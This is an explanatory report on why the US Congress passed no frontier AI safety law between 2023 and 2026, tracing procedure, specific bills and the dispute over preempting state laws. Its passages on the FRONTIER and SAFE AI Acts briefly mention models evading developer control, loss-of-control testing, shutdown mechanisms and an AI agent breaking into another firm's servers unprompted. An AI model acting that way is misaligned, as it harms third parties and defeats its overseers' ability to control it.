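# Why the US Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law, 2023 to 2026

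## What counts as a frontier AI safety law, and how a bill becomes law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers call the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, frontier developers. From January 2023, members of the US Congress held forums and hearings on the dangers of frontier AI and wrote many bills to deal with them. By early December 2026, none of the bills that would bind frontier developers had become law.

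A frontier AI safety law is a statute that puts binding duties on frontier developers to reduce severe risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, cites the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act as an example in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff. This Senate bill would require developers to evaluate their models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and guard against them. Other bills would require developers to publish safety documents, report serious incidents or get government approval before releasing a model.

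A law can meet this definition with fairly modest requirements. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, meets it. The act requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it gives their employees whistleblower protections (Center Forward, 2026). A similar federal disclosure law would count, but Congress did not pass one.

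Several other kinds of AI legislation fall outside the definition, including some that Congress has enacted. Research bills fund work on AI but place no requirements on companies. Rules for the government's own use of AI apply to agencies. For example, the PREPARED for AI Act would require federal agencies to weigh risks before buying AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. Deepfake laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, apply to people who publish certain images and the platforms that carry them. Chip export controls restrict the sale of hardware abroad. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, makes a similar distinction and excludes chips, data centers and export controls from its scope.

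Some bills are borderline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. A bill that gives CAISI a permanent legal footing does not count by itself, because it puts a duty on the office and none on developers. A bill that regulates developers does count, even if it also preempts (overrides) state laws. One example is a discussion draft that circulated in the House in June 2026. According to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note, the draft would put requirements on "large frontier developers" and would, for three years, preempt state laws on the development of AI models.

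Demands from the White House do not count either, because they are not statutes and a later president can drop them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report one such demand, that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. On 4 December 2026 they counted "three serious frontier AI bills on the table", all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed. This report therefore explains why Congress had enacted no frontier AI safety law as of early December 2026. The 119th Congress sits until 3 January 2027, so it could in principle still enact one.

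### From introduction to signature

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to the committee or committees with authority over its subject, a step called referral. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one as the primary committee (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). Each committee may work only on its own part. The Senate almost always sends a bill to a single committee, the one responsible for its main subject.

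Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill can advance without a hearing, but it seldom reaches the floor without a markup, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority. Supporters may spend months asking for one. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main frontier AI bills, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

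If a majority of the committee votes for a bill, the committee reports it, meaning it sends the bill to the full chamber. A subcommittee cannot do this. Until the formal filing, which may come some time after the vote, the bill is only "ordered reported".

A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, and many bills never leave it. In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what comes to the floor. The Senate majority leader has less control. He can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, which a single objection defeats, or he can move to proceed to it. In modern practice, that motion usually needs the support of three-fifths of the Senate before it comes to a vote. Agenda control is the power of leaders and chairs to decide which bills get a vote. Sponsors who lack it can only ask for one. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,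 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

The House passes most bills under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, writes terms of debate for each one. Once the House adopts those terms, it can pass the bill by a simple majority.

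In the Senate, a simple majority is enough to pass a bill but not to end debate on it. Opponents can filibuster the bill by prolonging debate or threatening to. The Senate can end debate through cloture, which starts with a motion signed by at least 16 senators. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (normally 60 of 100), no more than 30 hours of consideration remain before the final vote. A contested bill may need cloture twice, once on the motion to take it up and once on the bill itself. This takes days of floor time, so a bill with 60 supporters can still be passed over for other business.

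The two chambers must then agree on identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's bill without changes. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which both must approve.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The president vetoed thirteen measures in 2023 and 2024, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. A veto threat therefore hurts a bill's chances long before it reaches the president, because leaders have little reason to give floor time to one he will reject.

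### Riding on another bill, and running out of time

A proposal can also become law inside a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact every year. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military. Legal scholars and most press accounts treat it as "must pass" (Chuzi 2020, *Defense Lawmaking*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress has enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, and many policymakers see it as a way to legislate on other matters. The version for fiscal 2025 was 794 pages long.

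A proposal attached to a larger bill does not need its own floor slot or its own 60 votes, but the lawmakers who settle the larger bill's final text decide whether the proposal stays in. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes a stopgap spending bill from December 2024 that ran to nearly 1,550 pages and included measures on health care, investment in China and the site of RFK Stadium in Washington. Congress replaced that text with a much shorter one, so the stadium measure had to pass separately. It became the last law of that Congress.

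A bill must also pass both chambers within a single Congress, which lasts two years and has a session each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) explains that a pending bill keeps its place from the first session to the second but dies at the final adjournment of the second. The sponsor must then reintroduce it under a new number and start again from referral, even if one chamber had already passed it. Bills from 2023 and 2024 that had not passed both chambers lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Bills in the 119th Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed them.

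The lame duck session runs from the November election to that date. It is often busy, and members who are retiring or have lost their seats still vote in it. A president can sign a bill after the Congress that passed it has ended, if the bill reached him in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bill Presentment and the Pocket Veto at the Conclusion of a Congress* (2021), such a bill dies if he leaves it unsigned, and the next Congress would have to start over with a new bill.

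### How often bills become law

The combined figures for the two sessions of the 118th Congress give a base rate for how far bills get. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) covers the first session, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) covers the second.

| Stage | House bills | Senate bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10,556 | 5,646 | 16,202 |
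| Reported by a committee of the same chamber | 831 | 547 | 1,378 |
| Passed by the same chamber | 660 | 275 | 935 |
| Passed by the other chamber as well | 178 | 95 | 273 |

Members also introduced 352 joint resolutions, which can become law in the same way as bills. Out of all 16,554 measures came 274 public laws, the number of the last entry in the National Archives' *118th Congress* list. That is about 1.7%, or one in sixty. Most of the loss happens early. Committees reported only about one bill in twelve, whereas the number that then passed their own chamber was about two-thirds of the number reported. (A few bills reach the floor without a committee report, so the rows do not nest exactly.)

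The rate of one in sixty overstates the odds for a substantial bill that imposes costs on an industry, because many laws are trivial. Of the 48 laws that the National Archives list dates to 4 January 2025, 26 only name a post office. On the other hand, the count of laws does not separately include proposals enacted as part of larger bills, and the count of bills introduced includes near-duplicates and bills whose sponsors never expected a vote. The 118th Congress was also unproductive by the standard of recent decades.

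Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law in almost four years, despite repeated attempts and support in both parties. That needs explaining, even though the failure of any single AI bill is unremarkable.

An invented example shows why one obstacle may explain less than it seems to. Suppose a bill has an independent 0.7 chance of passing each of eight stages: referral, markup, report, floor scheduling, the House vote, Senate cloture and passage, agreement between the chambers, and signature. Its chance of enactment is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. If one stage became certain, say because the Senate abolished the filibuster and a majority supported the bill, the chance would rise only to about 8%, because seven uncertain stages would remain. A bill that died at cloture would probably have died at another stage without that hurdle.

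In practice, some stages are harder than others, as the table shows, and the chances at different stages are linked. A chair who expects the Senate to block a bill has less reason to hold a markup, and a president who wants the bill can help at every stage. If a broad change of this kind raised all eight chances from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of enactment would be about 43%. A cause that affects many stages can thus matter far more than one that affects only the stage where the bill visibly stops.

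### How to weigh the explanations

Observers have blamed industry lobbying, party conflict, rivalry between committees, the dispute over state laws, the White House, competition with China and weak pressure from voters. All seven explanations are consistent with no law passing, but they differ in their other predictions. If lobbying is the main cause, bills that the large developers accept should get further than bills they oppose. If committee rivalry is the main cause, bills that the House refers to several committees should do worse than bills it refers to one. If the main cause is low salience, meaning that voters give the issue little weight when they vote, bills should start to advance once voters begin to care.

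A second check is timing, since a cause has to be present when a bill stops. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in September 2026 to President Trump's opposition to regulation. His opposition as president may explain 2026, but it cannot explain the first two years, because the bills of the 118th Congress lapsed seventeen days before he took office.

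The third is comparison with similar bills. Congress has also struggled for years over data privacy and children's online safety, under the same Senate rules and with many of the same companies lobbying. If a privacy bill failed because of a dispute over state laws when nobody was arguing about a race with China, that supports the state-law explanation and makes the China one look less necessary. If a bill passed despite heavy lobbying, lobbying alone is not enough to stop one.

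These checks are limited because the cases are few and the supposed causes often occur together. Most bills stop without a vote, so no roll call records who opposed them, and much of the evidence comes from statements by chairs, leaders and sponsors, who have reasons to shift the blame. Two obstacles may also each have been enough to stop the same bill. In that case, removing only one would not have changed the outcome, even though both were real obstacles.

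## The bills and how far each one got

By early December 2026, no frontier AI safety bill had reached a floor vote in either chamber. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few would bind frontier developers. Most proposals that would bind them appeared in June 2026 or later, when the 119th Congress had seven months or less left.

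### Forums, a framework and a roadmap

In 2023 the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote a major bill. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December. The heads of several large technology companies attended the first, and the eighth dealt with catastrophic risks. Because the forums were not committee hearings, they were not tied to any particular bill.

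The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. It left most of the work on regulation to the committees, which it encouraged to decide when the law should require developers to test a model before release. That question is central to any frontier AI safety law, and the Senate's leaders had not proposed an answer eight months after the first forum.

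In September 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework under which companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would need a license from a new independent oversight body. To keep the license, a company would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. They did not turn the licensing plan into a bill during that Congress, so no committee voted on it.

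### The bills that cleared a Senate committee

The 118th Congress came closest to regulating AI developers with S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Republican John Thune introduced it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 15 November 2023. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, *S. 3312*, 2024) lists eight original sponsors, four from each party.

S. 3312 fits the definition of a frontier AI safety law only loosely, because its binding duties depended on what an AI system was used for rather than how capable it was. As introduced, the bill would have required companies to file transparency reports on systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. For systems with a critical role, such as running infrastructure, companies would have had to assess risks and certify that they met federal testing standards. A developer could have trained a model able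 to help design a weapon and owed little under the bill if nobody used the model for one of the listed purposes.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 on 31 July 2024. At the same markup it approved the TEST AI Act, a bill on methods for testing AI systems, and S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young. S. 4178 would have written the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, into law and had it develop voluntary standards, but would have imposed no duties on developers.

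S. 3312 and the TEST AI Act won committee approval but got no further than the Senate calendar. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that Cantwell did not formally report S. 3312 until 18 December 2024, four and a half months after the committee vote and with sixteen days left in the Congress. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* gives the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action and lists no votes. The TEST AI Act was one number earlier on the calendar, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*.

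Supporters had hoped that party leaders would add a set of AI bills to year-end legislation, but neither the defense authorization act nor the December stopgap spending bill included S. 3312 or S. 4178. The first version of the stopgap did include the Take It Down Act, but the shorter replacement left it out.

The House's bipartisan AI task force, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published its report on 17 December 2024 with 89 recommendations. It favored regulating AI step by step, through agencies that already oversaw particular industries. Both chairs later sponsored frontier AI bills with much more direct federal powers. Around the same time, Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*) would have created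 an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where it lapsed within weeks.

### A testing bill and a discussion draft

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which replaced the licensing in their earlier proposal with testing. The Energy Department would run the tests, and developers would have to submit any system above a set threshold of computing power before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its developer cannot stop. A year later the two senators were still asking leaders for a vote. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing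 informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put frontier AI rules in a much broader proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's summary, the rules include protocols for catastrophic risk, public transparency reports and regular reporting to the Department of Homeland Security. The proposal's frontier section would also override state laws on the same subject.

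In the House, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment without introducing it, so no committee can act on it. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, backed the release, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft is 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026).

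The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have had to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the draft would also have established CAISI in law. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

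### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had reworked the parts that concerned the Commerce Department and left out much of the rest. According to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, comments on the draft led the sponsors to narrow the clause overriding state laws and tighten the rules on audits and reporting.

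The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
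| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire an independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

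The independent verification organizations would be private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

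The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if the company used it only internally. An order based on a preliminary judgment would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and last up to 90 days. Renewing it would require a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

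Breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. Defying an emergency order could cost ten times that, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The sponsors gave these powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries require. The bill would have given a regulator broad power but specified little about how the office would work.

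Safety researchers nonetheless welcomed the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". His comment comes from a collection of praise that Trahan's office published, so it doesn't show what people in general thought of the bill. But several others quoted there also listed flaws, and Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "not perfect" and urged colleagues to back something that could pass that year.

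According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, with no later action listed as of September. On 1 September, Trahan was urging Energy and Commerce to take up the bill, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

### The House Science Committee's ten bills

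In the summer of 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills at a single markup, almost entirely by agreement. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, by the committee's Democrats, lists only two recorded votes on amendments, both on failed Democratic changes to a bill about AI education. The committee settled the other amendments by voice vote, or their sponsors withdrew them.

Most of the ten titles concern federal data, education, the workforce, computing for researchers or the measurement of data centers' energy use. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act and the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) are closer to safety. Obernolte replaced the text of H.R. 9363 with a new version, and the committee then accepted amendments from the Democrats Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee and George Whitesides. The markup list gives amendments and results but does not describe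 the bill's provisions, so it is not evidence that H.R. 9363 is a frontier AI safety bill. The committee mainly has authority over research and standards agencies, so its bills are less likely to impose binding duties on companies.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. It also mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties for developers of advanced AI. That description matches the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), but the bill's record shows no committee approval.

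### Shutdown bills and a ban

Other members wrote narrower bills about stopping a dangerous system. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut those systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). An order to halt a model is useless if the developer has no means of halting it, and the bill addresses that gap. But a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

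In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products, and more proposals followed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a Senate bill on 16 September that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. That month Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban AI far more capable than people. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

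Sanders had earlier sponsored a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of AI data centers. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), one condition for lifting the halt is a law under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. The bill would not itself set up that review.

None of these bills had a prospect of quick action. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey in which members of Congress from both parties expected nothing to move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the AP that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

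Several other bills from 2026 concerned frontier AI without regulating what developers build:

- Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, again with voluntary standards and a legal footing for CAISI, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*.
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help in pacing automated AI development.
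- A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with House partners, would let AI companies and security researchers share more information about threats, as the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff explained in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

### Three proposals at the end of 2026

The strongest proposals came after the November election. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to her news release. The same day, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's and Schiff's releases.

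All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they assign testing differently. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would answer directly to the regulator, but the government would have to recruit enough qualified people. Using private verifiers would avoid much of that hiring, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which could weaken the verifier's independence. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, because that version also ordered yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

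The bills also differ on what happens if the government does nothing. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that barred developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an order. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

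The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into another firm's servers without being told to, the developer would be liable even if it had filed all its safety reports. The July FRONTIER Act used civil penalties for breaking its rules, which punish the developer but do not compensate the firm that was harmed.

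The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into building them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They see delay as the bill's main weakness, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill had been enacted on the last day of that Congress, 3 January 2027, those measures would have begun in July 2028. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

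None of the three would override stronger state laws, a change from the June draft and the July bill. Trahan's bill lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, who was still in talks with her in early December but had not signed on to the revised version. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three with support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said its sponsors were still seeking input from experts and working with the committees in charge of the subject. With a month left in the Congress, further action seemed likely to wait until 2027.

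### Where the bills stopped

The table lists the main proposals that would put duties on AI developers. It also includes S. 4178 because a committee approved it. Stages are as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main duty on developers | Furthest stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Get a license from an oversight body | Published outline, September 2023 |
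| S. 3312, accountability bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Risk assessments and reports for listed uses | Reported by Senate Commerce, 18 December 2024 |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | None; voluntary standards | Approved by Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 |
| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney (R), Reed (D) | Evaluate models for weapons and cyber risks | Referral to Senate Commerce, December 2024 |
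| S. 2938, AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Submit models for Energy Department tests | Introduction, September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Risk protocols and transparency reports | Published proposal, by June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Risk frameworks, safety and incident reports | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frameworks, audits, outside verification | Referral to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
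| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Introduction, 23 July 2026 |
| Kennedy shutdown bill | Kennedy (R) | Build in a shutdown mechanism | Introduction planned for 16 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Do not build superintelligence | Introduction, September 2026 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Outside verification; no federal safety standards | Published summary, 19 November 2026 |
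| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Meet federal standards; admit government evaluators | Discussion draft, by 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Get approval before release | Introduction, 3 December 2026 |

Only the two Senate bills of July 2024 got out of committee. One regulated AI according to how it was used, and the other placed no requirements on anyone. The bills aimed at frontier developers stopped at referral or earlier, and none appears to have had a markup. None of these bills came up for a cloture vote, so the Senate filibuster cannot have defeated them directly, though it may have discouraged committee chairs from acting. The main question is why the chairs did not schedule markups.

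Eight of the fourteen proposals date from June 2026 or later, including three from after the election. A bill that appears in the last weeks of a Congress will almost certainly lapse whoever opposes it, so the failure of the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act by December 2026 is weak evidence for any of the seven explanations. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill provides better evidence because it was pending for more than a year.

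Other AI measures did get floor votes. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. The Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and in June the House passed a children's online safety package with rules for chatbots, according to Steptoe. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That vote concerned state powers and created no federal safety duty.

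Defense and spending laws have included smaller provisions that do not bind developers. The spending law for fiscal 2024 allowed up to $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Defense Department to create a steering committee on the future of advanced AI. In June 2026, Franklin said he was working to secure more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 spending bills.

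## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

A developer trains an AI model once and then offers it in every state, so one large state's rules on training or testing in effect apply nationwide. Developers and many Republicans therefore wanted Congress to write a single national rule and override state laws. Many Democrats, many governors and some Republicans in Congress refused to give up state laws for a weak federal law or none at all.

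Those who wanted to override state AI laws and those who wanted federal safety duties needed each other. Only Congress could override all the state laws at once, and doing so normally required some Democratic votes in the Senate. Supporters of safety duties needed Republican leaders, who from January 2025 decided which bills got a vote in either chamber. The obvious trade was an override in return for federal safety duties, so their supporters had to accept preemption to get a federal bill.

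No state had a frontier AI safety law in 2023, so there was little to bargain over. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*. He signed a later bill, SB 53, in 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

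The table simplifies the bargaining problem to two sides and four outcomes.

| Outcome | Supporters of one national rule | Defenders of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | States keep adding rules | State laws stay, with no federal duties |
| Preemption alone | State rules go and nothing replaces them (best) | State laws go and nothing replaces them (worst) |
| Safety duties alone | Federal duties come on top of state rules (worst) | Federal duties add to state laws (best) |
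| Both | One set of rules, with real duties | Federal duties, but less state power |

Each side's best outcome is the other's worst, so the only plausible deal combines an override of state laws with federal duties. Each side will accept that deal only if it prefers it to no law. As an invented example, suppose no law is worth 0 to everyone. An override is worth 5 to supporters of a national rule and -5 to defenders of state laws. Modest federal duties are worth -1 to the supporters and 3 to the defenders. The package would be worth 4 to the supporters and -2 to the defenders, so the defenders would refuse it.

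Either of two changes to the deal could leave both sides better off than with no law. Congress could strengthen the duties until they are worth 7 to the defenders of state laws and a loss of 4 to supporters of the override. Or it could keep the modest duties and narrow the override until it is worth 2 to its supporters and a loss of only 1 to the defenders. But a deal gets harder to reach as states pass more laws, because the defenders then have more to lose.

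### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans first tried to override state AI laws without imposing federal safety duties on developers. On 11 May 2025 the Energy and Commerce Committee released budget text that barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The clause was in a section about buying commercial AI for federal computer systems.

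The budget bill was attractive because budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending by a simple majority, with no filibuster. The moratorium could therefore advance without Democratic support, according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as a ban on fraud. The House Rules Committee later exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

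The Energy and Commerce Committee approved its text by 29 to 24 on 14 May, along party lines, the National Law Review reported. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a huge tax and immigration bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it.

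Obernolte, the moratorium's most prominent defender in the House, told NOTUS he wanted to replace it with a federal framework in "months, not years". At the time, no member had introduced a comprehensive bill on AI development in that Congress, and House leaders had not renewed the AI task force he had led. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, agreed that one national debate would be better than 50 sets of laws, but said the states were acting because "Congress isn't doing it".

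At a House hearing on 21 May, Obernolte argued that the states were hindering a federal AI law because they felt a "creative ownership" of their own rules. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations* (Gross, 2025) reported that critics asked why state laws should stop Congress from writing its own. Their objection had merit, because Congress had also failed to pass a comprehensive law in 2023 and 2024, when there were fewer state laws. Marc Bhargava, a venture investor who testified against overregulation, said the states had acted partly because the federal government had not.

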